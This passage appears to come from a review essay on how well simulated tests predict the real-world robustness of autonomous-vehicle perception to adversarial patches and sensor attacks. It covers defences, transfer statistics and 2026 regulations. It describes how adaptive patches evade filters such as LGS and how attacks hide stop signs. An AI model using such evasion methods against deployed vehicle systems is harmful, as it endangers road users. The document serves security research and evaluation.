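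The detection score they used, the area under the ROC curve, can hide such a failure. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose alarm scores on simulated images are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for clean images and 3 for attacked ones. The area is then 98%, and an alarm threshold of 1.645 gives false alarms on 5% of clean images. If every score rises by 1 on real images, the area is still 98%, but the same threshold gives false alarms on 26% of clean images.

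The clean images in this comparison had no patch on the billboard, so a defence that reacts to any colourful billboard would score well, much as detectors trained on random noise found the APRICOT patches. The sets with random patches already exist and would make a harder test.

Later papers ran similar tests of defences in simulation. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) used one of the CARLA-GEAR billboard scenes. *AD²* (2026) trained an attack detector on CARLA images from one driving route and tested it on another, with software adding the same three kinds of attack to both. The separate routes show that the detector hasn't merely memorised a street. But because training and testing used the same renderer and attack software, the detector may be recognising the way the software imitates the attacks rather than the attacks themselves.

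### Adversarially trained models on unfamiliar images

There is much more evidence on adversarial training, but it concerns small changes to every pixel rather than patches, and none of it compares a simulator with a camera. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models, mostly adversarially trained, on images that differ from their training data. Some of these images come from other collections, including drawings and cartoons. The rest are standard test images with noise, blur, weather or other disturbances added by software. The study computed new attacks on these images, so its results measure the models' robustness rather than whether an old perturbation still works.

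Robust accuracy is the share of images a model still gets right under attack. It fell by an average of 18 to 20 percentage points for models trained on CIFAR-10's small images, and by an average of 27 points for models trained on ImageNet's photographs. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models. Its last column shows results on the original images under kinds of attack that were not used in training.

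| Training method | Original images | Changed images | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDM (larger model) | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| HAT | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% |
| HE | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| FBF | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% |

Li and colleagues say that the most robust models lose the most. This is true in percentage points, but BDM kept a larger share of its robust accuracy on the changed images (63%) than FBF did (58%). Part of BDM's fall came from ordinary mistakes, since its accuracy without an attack dropped from 93% to 76%. BDM also became easier to attack. Among the images it recognised without an attack, the attack succeeded on about 24% of the original ones and 42% of the changed ones.

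The ranking of the models changed much less than their scores. For most kinds of change, a straight line predicts robust accuracy on the new images from robust accuracy on the old ones, with $R^2$ above 0.9. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues had reported a similar trend in *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, but Li and colleagues note that that trend was based on 39 models and three kinds of change.

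Across the 20 CIFAR-10 models the paper lists individually, robustness on the original images has a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with robustness on the changed images, but only 0.73 with robustness to unfamiliar attacks. The biggest jump in the published ranking, HE's rise from 70th to 3rd, also came from unfamiliar attacks. Testing on the wrong images is therefore less likely to lead to the wrong choice of model than testing with the wrong attack.

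The straight-line relationship was weakest for noise, fog, contrast and certain unusual image collections, and some of these exceptions matter for cameras. HAT lost 46 points of robust accuracy under one kind of noise, compared with an average of 9, and its overall rank fell from 22nd to 57th. A simulated test without sensor noise could miss this weakness. For fog on ImageNet, the slope of the line was about 0.1, so a 10-point gain on clear images came with a gain of about 1 point in fog.

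Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained models on several types of image and tested them on a type left out of training. The table gives the results for one form of adversarial training. Its last two columns divide robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy, which gives the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack.

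| Dataset | Robust accuracy, familiar type | Robust accuracy, new type | Correct answers that survived, familiar type | Correct answers that survived, new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.0% | 56.7% | 82% | 75% |
| OfficeHome | 52.3% | 34.0% | 73% | 65% |
| VLCS | 58.8% | 47.1% | 74% | 68% |
| TerraIncognita | 52.9% | 4.0% | 74% | 14% |

On the first three datasets, most of the loss came from poorer recognition, and the models resisted attacks on the images they still recognised nearly as well as before. On TerraIncognita, robustness almost disappeared. That dataset consists entirely of photographs from wildlife cameras in different places, yet the change of location did far more damage than the changes of artistic style in PACS, which mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches.

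Alhamoud and colleagues also found that the visual similarity between the familiar and new images did not predict well how much robustness carried over. A simulator that looks more realistic may therefore be no better for predicting robustness. Of the two training methods, the one that was stronger on familiar images was again stronger on new ones in all four datasets, but the differences were small.

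Adversarial training didn't improve ordinary accuracy on the new image types in these tests. It may do so in other fields, such as bird sound classification, according to the title of *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025).

### Models trained on synthetic images

The closest thing to a direct test is to train a model on synthetic images and attack it on real ones. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) did this in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, using models trained only on pictures from image generators rather than simulator renderings. They attacked the models on ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

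A ResNet50 trained on photographs classified 80.1% of clean images correctly and 16.7% of attacked ones, so it kept 21% of its accuracy under attack. The same design trained on generated images scored 42.9% and 1.3%, keeping only 3%. For ViT-B, another design, the shares kept were 27% with photographs and 10% with generated images. SynCLR, trained on 600 million generated images, recognised clean photographs as well as the ResNet50 trained on real ones, but kept only 8% of its accuracy under attack. Good accuracy on real images therefore doesn't show that robustness has carried over.

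None of these models had adversarial training, and their training differed in more than the source of the images. MAE, which learned from photographs, kept just 2%. The comparison also lacks an attack on generated images, so it is unclear whether the models lost robustness when moved to photographs or never had any.

Synthetic images do not seem to do this harm when they supplement real ones. Li and colleagues found that adding real images to adversarial training had no clear advantage over adding synthetic ones, except in how far resistance to unfamiliar attacks exceeded the general trend. Singh and colleagues got the best robustness from a mixture of real and synthetic images.

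In *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*, Jin and Rinard (2020) trained a classifier on one drawing of each of 43 German traffic signs. During training, they put the drawings on difficult backgrounds and altered them with small adversarial changes. Together, these steps raised the classifier's accuracy on real photographs from 72.0% to 95.9%.

Their attack test used the drawings instead of the photographs and changed only the background. The accuracy of a classifier trained on real signs fell to zero under the strongest attacks. But that classifier was already making extra mistakes on the drawings before any attack, so the test favoured the classifier trained on drawings. Attacking both classifiers on the real photographs would have been a fairer comparison.

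### Why simulation can mislead in both directions

A defence can look better in simulation than it is because it has learned to recognise the simulation. A pasted patch may have perfectly sharp edges, no shadow, and less noise than the photograph around it. A filter trained on such images can find patches by these signs, which are missing from a photograph of a printed patch. Hingun and colleagues suspected that one of REAP's adversarially trained detectors had learned a similar shortcut.

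Simulated tests can also make a defence look weaker than it is, either because the simulated attack is stronger than a real one could be or because rendered images confuse the model even without an attack. For instance, REAP's adversarially trained detectors looked much more vulnerable in the simple pasting test.

The attacker's knowledge matters as well. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If $D$ is a filter that cleans the image before the model reads it, the attacker no longer optimises the patch for the original image but for the filtered one:

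$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\,L(D(\mathcal{A}(x,p,\tau)),\,\theta,\,y)\,\big].$$

For a defence that raises an alarm, the attacker also subtracts a penalty for a high alarm score from the attack's objective. Nesti and colleagues left out such attacks because their paper was about the tool, so their results apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

Zheng and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, which got past many of the filters. SAC was easy to defeat. LGS detects sharp changes between pixels, so the attacker could evade it by making the patch smoother. Z-Mask and Jedi were harder to evade, because a patch that avoids the strong activity or dense information they detect is also a weaker patch. PAD coped best with adaptive attacks on composited images and was largely unaffected, but it was also the filter that failed on ordinary photographs.

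The tests may overestimate PAD's resistance to attacks. Zheng and colleagues say PAD resists them because its complex segmentation model makes the gradients hard to optimise, and DIFFender does so because of randomness in its diffusion model. Both features hinder one method of searching for attacks, and a different method might succeed. Croce and colleagues warn that evaluations of robustness are error-prone and tend to overestimate it. In one large study, almost all the defences were less robust against a standard set of stronger attacks than their original papers had reported.

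Certified defences avoid this problem because they guarantee a result for every possible pattern, whether it looks rendered or printed, within set limits on the number and size of patches. But in the benchmark, the two certified defences reached only 68% to 71% average precision against one or two patches, while PAD and NutNet stayed above 80%.

Zheng and colleagues don't describe any physical test of an adaptive patch. Printing might weaken one, because the pattern has to survive both the camera and the filter. Against a filter such as LGS, though, a smoother patch both prints better and is harder to find. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* predicts the same for filters that search for sharp pixel changes, but doesn't test it. In the phone photographs, LGS did remove the printed patches shown, although the attacks had included a term for smoothness.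 To settle the question, researchers would have to optimise a patch against LGS, print it, and photograph it next to an ordinary patch and a harmless one of the same size.

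## What a robustness claim made on synthetic data can support

A laboratory that tests a model on synthetic data usually wants to draw a real-world conclusion, such as that a particular attack works, that a model is vulnerable, that one defence beats another, or that a system is safe enough to use. The same attack success rate in simulation can be good evidence for one of these conclusions and almost no evidence for another.

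| Claim | What simulated evidence gives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| This attack works in the world | A pattern worth printing | Proof that the pattern survives the printer, the light and the sensor |
| This model is vulnerable | A weakness on those images, for an attacker with the stated access | Proof that someone can exploit it through a real sensor |
| Defence A beats defence B | A comparison under many attacks and conditions | Real images, and attacks designed against each defence |
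| This system is safe enough | Failures to fix, including ones too dangerous to stage | Any limit on what an untried attack could do |

The claim that an attack works is the easiest to settle, because a laboratory can print the pattern and photograph it next to a harmless one. Simulation mainly reduces how many patterns need printing, by an amount that varies. On the model car, 22 of the 32 attacks that worked in simulation also worked physically. Stickers computed on research models hid signs from production cars in only 2 of 30 combinations, but those cars also ran different models from the ones used to compute the stickers.

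A claim that a model is vulnerable is incomplete unless it specifies what the attacker knows and can change. In the radar tests, one method succeeded 25% of the time when the attacker had only simulated data and 52% of the time with measured data, against the same victim models. The 25% figure is a reasonable minimum for a better-informed attacker, who can still use the attack made with simulated data. But both attackers could change any pixel in the file, so neither figure applies to someone who has to place reflectors on a vehicle.

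Comparing two defences is less demanding, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. Even so, the filter PAD came second on composited images but fell behind many of the others on phone photographs. Checking a ranking on real images takes fairly little work, since researchers can run every filter on the same photographs. If two filters disagree on 10 of 100 independent photographs and one of them is right on 9 of those 10, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. Testing adaptive attacks takes more work because each defence needs its own printed patch. Researchers often skip these tests. Only three of the eight defence papers in *SoK* included one in any form.

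Safety is the hardest claim to support, because it covers the whole system and every attack that someone might bring to it.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all attacks that an attacker could carry out, and let $s(a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ on the real system. The attacker will choose the best one, so the system's vulnerability is

$$V=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s(a).$$

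A laboratory can test only some of these attacks, a set $T$. Apart from chance errors in the measured rates, physical tests then give a lower bound:

$$\max_{a\in T} s(a)\;\le\; V .$$

Testing more attacks can raise the lower bound on $V$ but never gives an upper bound. Simulated tests replace the real success rate $s(a)$ with $s_{\text{sim}}(a)$, which can be higher or lower. The best simulated result is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on $V$, so neither success nor failure in simulation establishes whether the real system is safe.

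When an attack works in simulation but fails on a real sensor, the failure shows only that this particular pattern, made with what the attacker knew, didn't work. A better attack might still succeed. Better design raised the success rate of printed patches against a person detector from 22% to 74%, and better equipment raised the number of false points that researchers could insert into one lidar's data from 200 to more than 6,000.

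Establishing an upper bound requires evidence other than a list of failed attacks. A certified defence provides a bound within set limits on the size and number of patches. Physical limits can provide another by shrinking $\mathcal{A}$. For example, a flat patch that covers only a few pixels of the camera's image can't carry a detailed pattern, however it is designed. Such arguments apply to one kind of attack at a time, so the limit on a patch's pixels doesn't rule out a laser attack on the lidar.

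Stating what $\mathcal{A}$ includes makes a claim easier to check. *AdvScene*, for example, covers fixed, printable, flat patches in mostly static scenes. It leaves out specially shaped adversarial objects and displays that change over time, so a model that resists every patch in the test may still be vulnerable to those attacks.

### The case that digital tests overstate the threat

The 2017 paper *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* argued that a moving camera would defeat most attacks. *SoK* describes this as an early belief overturned by two 2018 papers that demonstrated physical attacks on object detectors. However, the experiment in *SoK* supports part of the older view, for a different reason.

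The experiment used three published ways of hiding a stop sign: ShapeShifter, RP2 and SIB. The researchers put each attacked sign into a driving simulator and ran a pipeline with detection, tracking, planning and control. They tried all 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three weather conditions and three lighting conditions.

The attacks were very strong when judged only by their effect on the detector. ShapeShifter fooled it in more than 90% of frames within 10 m of the sign, and at 10 mph RP2 and SIB each fooled it in 50 consecutive frames. But RP2 and SIB never made the simulated car run the stop sign, and ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph. The detector had usually recognized the sign from further away, before the attack took effect, and the tracker kept a record of it. At 10 mph, ShapeShifter hid the sign for enough frames that the tracker deleted the record. The paper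 also cites an estimate that an attack on a camera detector can succeed in up to 98% of frames and still not affect tracking.

The production-car tests two years later give this simulated result some support. RP2 and SIB, which never succeeded in the simulator, each succeeded in one of four stop-sign combinations on real cars. The simulation matched the usual outcome but missed one vulnerable car, whose software only the manufacturer could have copied into a simulator. The effect of speed may not carry over either, since three of the four cars remembered signs for a long time, and a slow approach wouldn't help an attacker overcome that.

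The experiment also covered only hiding attacks, which tracking resists better than attacks that create a false sign.

Another reason why fooling a model may not endanger a car is that attack designers often ignore the vehicle's physical properties, such as how sharply it can brake or steer and where its sensors sit. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work for this point.

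### The case that simulation misses the worst attacks

Conversely, a simulator may contain only the weaknesses that somebody built into it. A typical simulator can't reproduce the pulsed lamp's effect on a camera, and dataset studies of lidar mostly left out the flooding attack that worked on newer sensors.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues add that tests that are static, purely digital or limited to perception rarely reveal the weaknesses of a whole system. The physical model car's poorer recovery after leaving the track is a small example.

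*SoK* defends simulation on two grounds, the first of which is a direct comparison. It compares detection results from 20 physical drives towards a sign attacked with ShapeShifter with results from a similar simulated road. The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, and the paper concludes that the simulator is good enough for this type of attack. That is a fair reading of a limited test, but part of the correlation may come from distance alone, since a detector finds a nearby sign more easily than a distant one in both settings. Repeating the comparison with a clean sign would show how much of the correlation is due to the attack.

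Another argument is that a simulator is one more environment, and a practical attack should be able to adapt to it. This argument holds for an adversarial patch, because light, distance and angle exist in both simulation and the real world, but not for an attack on sensor hardware that the simulator doesn't model.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns how published attacks usually perform and the other concerns $V$. Most published stop-sign attacks are probably less dangerous to cars than their per-frame success rates suggest, but that is little evidence of how dangerous the best attack by someone who has studied a particular car would be.

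### How rarely researchers test the whole system

*SoK* covers 53 papers on attacks and defences in autonomous driving, mainly from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021. Its tables have 63 entries because some papers deal with several components.

| Kind of evaluation | Share |
|---|---|
| Tested the targeted component | 90.5% |
| Tested the component and nothing more | 74.6% |
| Tested the whole driving system | 25.4% |
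| Tested the whole system, camera object detection only | 7.4% |

The rate of whole-system testing is especially low for camera object detection, the subject of most of the patch studies. By comparison, all the attack papers in a survey of drone security tested the whole system, as did 94% of those in a survey of speech recognition. Cost probably explains much of the difference. *SoK* puts the price of a suitable self-driving vehicle at about $250,000, and testing a drone or a speech recogniser costs far less.

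These figures don't measure how many tests were physical, because a whole-system test can be entirely simulated and a test of one component can use a printed sign and a real camera. Among the papers that *SoK* lists by method, three used a real vehicle for the whole-system test and eight used simulation. Repeating the work is also difficult because only 7 of 34 papers from security conferences released their code, and only 1 of the 12 papers on sensor attacks did.

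Newer surveys don't provide a directly comparable figure. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues narrowed 9,748 search results to 1,125 candidates, and then to 21 papers on attacks that cause the whole vehicle system to fail. They chose the candidates largely by where they were published, so 1,125 isn't a count of attack papers. Still, 21 papers is a small basis for a taxonomy of an entire field. Of the 237 works reviewed by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, 79 are specifically about autonomous systems and the rest are about computer vision in general. The three surveys had different rules for what to include, so comparing them can't show whether testing has improved since 2021.

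### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

If real tests are scarce, it makes sense to combine them with simulation. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with a control variate, a cheap measurement that varies together with the expensive one. Their method starts from $n$ matched pairs. For scene $i$, let $F_i$ be the real result and $G_i$ the simulated one, for instance 1 if an attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The laboratory also runs $k$ further scenes in simulation alone, with results $G'_j$. The estimate of the real average is

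$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F_i-\beta G_i\big)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j ,$$

where the weight $\beta$ depends on how closely the two kinds of result move together.

Suppose a laboratory tests a patch in 40 scenes, both physically and in a simulator. The attack succeeds in 20 scenes in each setting, and the outcomes match in 36 of the 40, so the correlation is 0.8 and the weight is about 0.8. In 5,000 further simulated scenes, the attack succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 50% in the original 40. The original scenes were therefore somewhat harder for the attack than the larger set, so the estimate of the real success rate rises from 50% to 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58%.

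The gain in precision depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the paired results. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu})=\frac{1}{n}\Big(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\Big)\mathrm{Var}(F).$$

Without simulation it would be $\mathrm{Var}(F)/n$, so the $n$ real trials are worth

$$n_{\text{equiv}}=\frac{n}{1-\dfrac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2}$$

real trials on their own. The table gives this number for 40 real trials.

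| Correlation | 40 extra simulated trials | 400 extra | Practically unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 42 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 52 | 53 |
| 0.8 | 59 | 96 | 111 |
| 0.95 | 73 | 223 | 410 |

When simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.8, running many simulations nearly triples the effective number of real trials. Even a million simulated runs add the equivalent of just four real trials if the correlation is 0.3.

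Luo and colleagues found that simulated and real results correlated strongly in one test and barely in another. They measured the distance to the nearest vehicle in real drives through intersections and in reconstructions of those drives. The correlation was 0.995, and 138 real drives with 781 extra simulated ones were as informative as 807 real drives. This close agreement is less surprising given that the simulator rebuilt each scene from the recorded drive and used the same driving policy. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following a commanded speed was only 0.07, and simulation brought almost no benefit.

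They then trained a small model to predict the robot's real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only 6%, because the trials used for training could no longer count towards the estimate. The paper says the same improvement would otherwise have needed 38% more real tests, but that figure appears to leave out the 50 training trials. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, a 6% reduction corresponds to about 6% more tests.

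### What correlation to expect for attacks

Neither *Sim2Val* nor the related robotics work involved an attacker, so the correlation for adversarial attacks is an open question. The table of 36 paired model-car laps gives one indication, a correlation of about 0.44 between failing in simulation and failing on the physical car. At that correlation, adding unlimited simulated laps to the 36 physical ones would estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 45 physical laps alone.

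A large transfer gap can itself keep the correlation between simulated and real outcomes low. If an attack succeeds in 90% of simulated trials and 60% of real ones, many outcomes must differ, so the correlation can be at most 0.41. At that correlation, 40 real trials combined with simulation give about as much precision as 48 real trials alone. A continuous simulated measurement, such as the lowest detection score during an approach, avoids this limit and may predict the real outcome better than a simulated success or failure.

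The laboratory also has to estimate the correlation from its few real trials. An observed correlation of 0.8 in 40 pairs is compatible with a true value of roughly 0.65 to 0.89, so those 40 trials could be equivalent to about 70 to 190 trials.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) takes a more cautious approach. Its method, SureSim, uses prediction-powered inference, which corrects many predictions with a few reliable measurements. SureSim averages the simulated results and then adds the average difference between real and simulated results in the matched pairs, which amounts to fixing $\beta$ at about 1 when simulations are plentiful. It then calculates a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, provided the scenes are random draws from the same population.

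The experiments tested robot arms on picking up about 120 toy kitchen objects, using 60 paired trials for each estimate and hundreds or thousands of further simulations.

| Robot policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

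At a correlation of 0.72, the control-variate formula would predict a saving of nearly half. The saving here is smaller partly because the method produces intervals with a guarantee. Control-variate intervals lack that guarantee, and in a test where the true answer was approximately known, they became less likely to contain it as the researchers added simulations. A laboratory that wants to publish a safety figure therefore has good reason to accept the smaller saving.

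The fixed weight is a disadvantage when the simulator predicts real results poorly. If real and simulated results vary equally, this estimate is more precise than one from real trials alone only when their correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, combining 40 real trials with simulations would be about as precise as using 29 real trials alone. Badithela and colleagues recommend first checking that the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do.

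Their correlation also came partly from deliberate work. They scanned the real background, matched the cameras, and adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. For each real run, they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions. An attack study could likewise average over several renders of each view, with small changes in the camera's position, because an exact pose is hard to reproduce.

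### An average over the attacks somebody chose

All these methods estimate an average over the population the trials came from. If the 40 real scenes were all in daylight, the estimate applies only to daylight, however many night scenes the laboratory simulates. Correcting the night scenes with pairs recorded by day would assume that the simulator makes the same errors by day and by night. Luo and colleagues warn that real test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous situations, which violates the assumption of random sampling.

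Attacks raise a more serious difficulty, because an attacker doesn't choose at random. If 99 of 100 possible patches never work and one always does, the average success rate is 1%. A precise estimate of that average would be correct, but the attacker will print the patch that works, so $V$ is 100%. A laboratory that picks 40 of the patches at random for physical tests has a 60% chance of missing that patch.

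Simulation can help find that patch if the patch also works in the simulator. The laboratory should then print the patches that did best in simulation and report their results separately from those of a random sample, because the random sample supports the estimate of the average, while the selected patches raise the lower bound on $V$. If the patch works only because of something the simulator leaves out, it will fail in simulation like the other 99, and no correction based on the other patches will reveal it.

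Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a version of this problem exists even without an attacker. They describe their statistical check as one part of validation, alongside measurements of rare extreme outcomes and tests for known failures.

### What the rules ask of simulated evidence

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, gives the UN Regulation's number as 185. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, expected the rules to enter into force within about a month.

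Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires evidence from virtual tests, test tracks and real roads. According to UN News (2026), virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

The rules therefore accept simulation only alongside other evidence, and only if the manufacturer can show that the simulator can be trusted. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the March draft, notes that the draft relies on this kind of assurance instead of explicit performance metrics. This approach suits a field where the right threshold would differ between a braking test and a sensor noise test, but it leaves a great deal to the assessor's judgment. A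 draft guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs describes as covering frameworks for simulation credibility, was due for refinement before a UNECE working group's session in September 2026.

Showing that a simulator is credible for ordinary driving wouldn't show that its attack results are credible. The simulator may reproduce braking distances and the rate at which a detector finds pedestrians, but still render an adversarial patch in colours that no printer can produce. To use simulated attacks in a safety case, a manufacturer would need matched pairs that include the attack and a harmless control, for each type of attack and each sensor.

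Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses attacks more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure, and it lists inputs designed to make a model err among the threats that developers must address where appropriate. It doesn't prescribe a test for such inputs or a way to judge results obtained on synthetic data. The Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle legislation, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to most cars.

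NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, a voluntary guide to terms and methods, discusses transfer between models but sets no standard for measuring transfer from a simulator to a sensor. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point out that two safety standards, ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, emphasize the connection between a model's errors and failures of the whole system. Most of the papers in *SoK* did not test that connection.

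The international motoring federation FIA calls the UNECE rules a beginning and cautions against treating them as final proof of the technology. The rules require continuous monitoring of vehicles in service, which could eventually supply the real sensor data that attack studies lack. But if an attack hides a sign from a car's software, the car's log will contain no detection of that sign, and a manufacturer that records only the errors its software detects would miss the attack. Monitoring would therefore have to keep some raw images and compare them with a map or with what other cars recorded at the same place.
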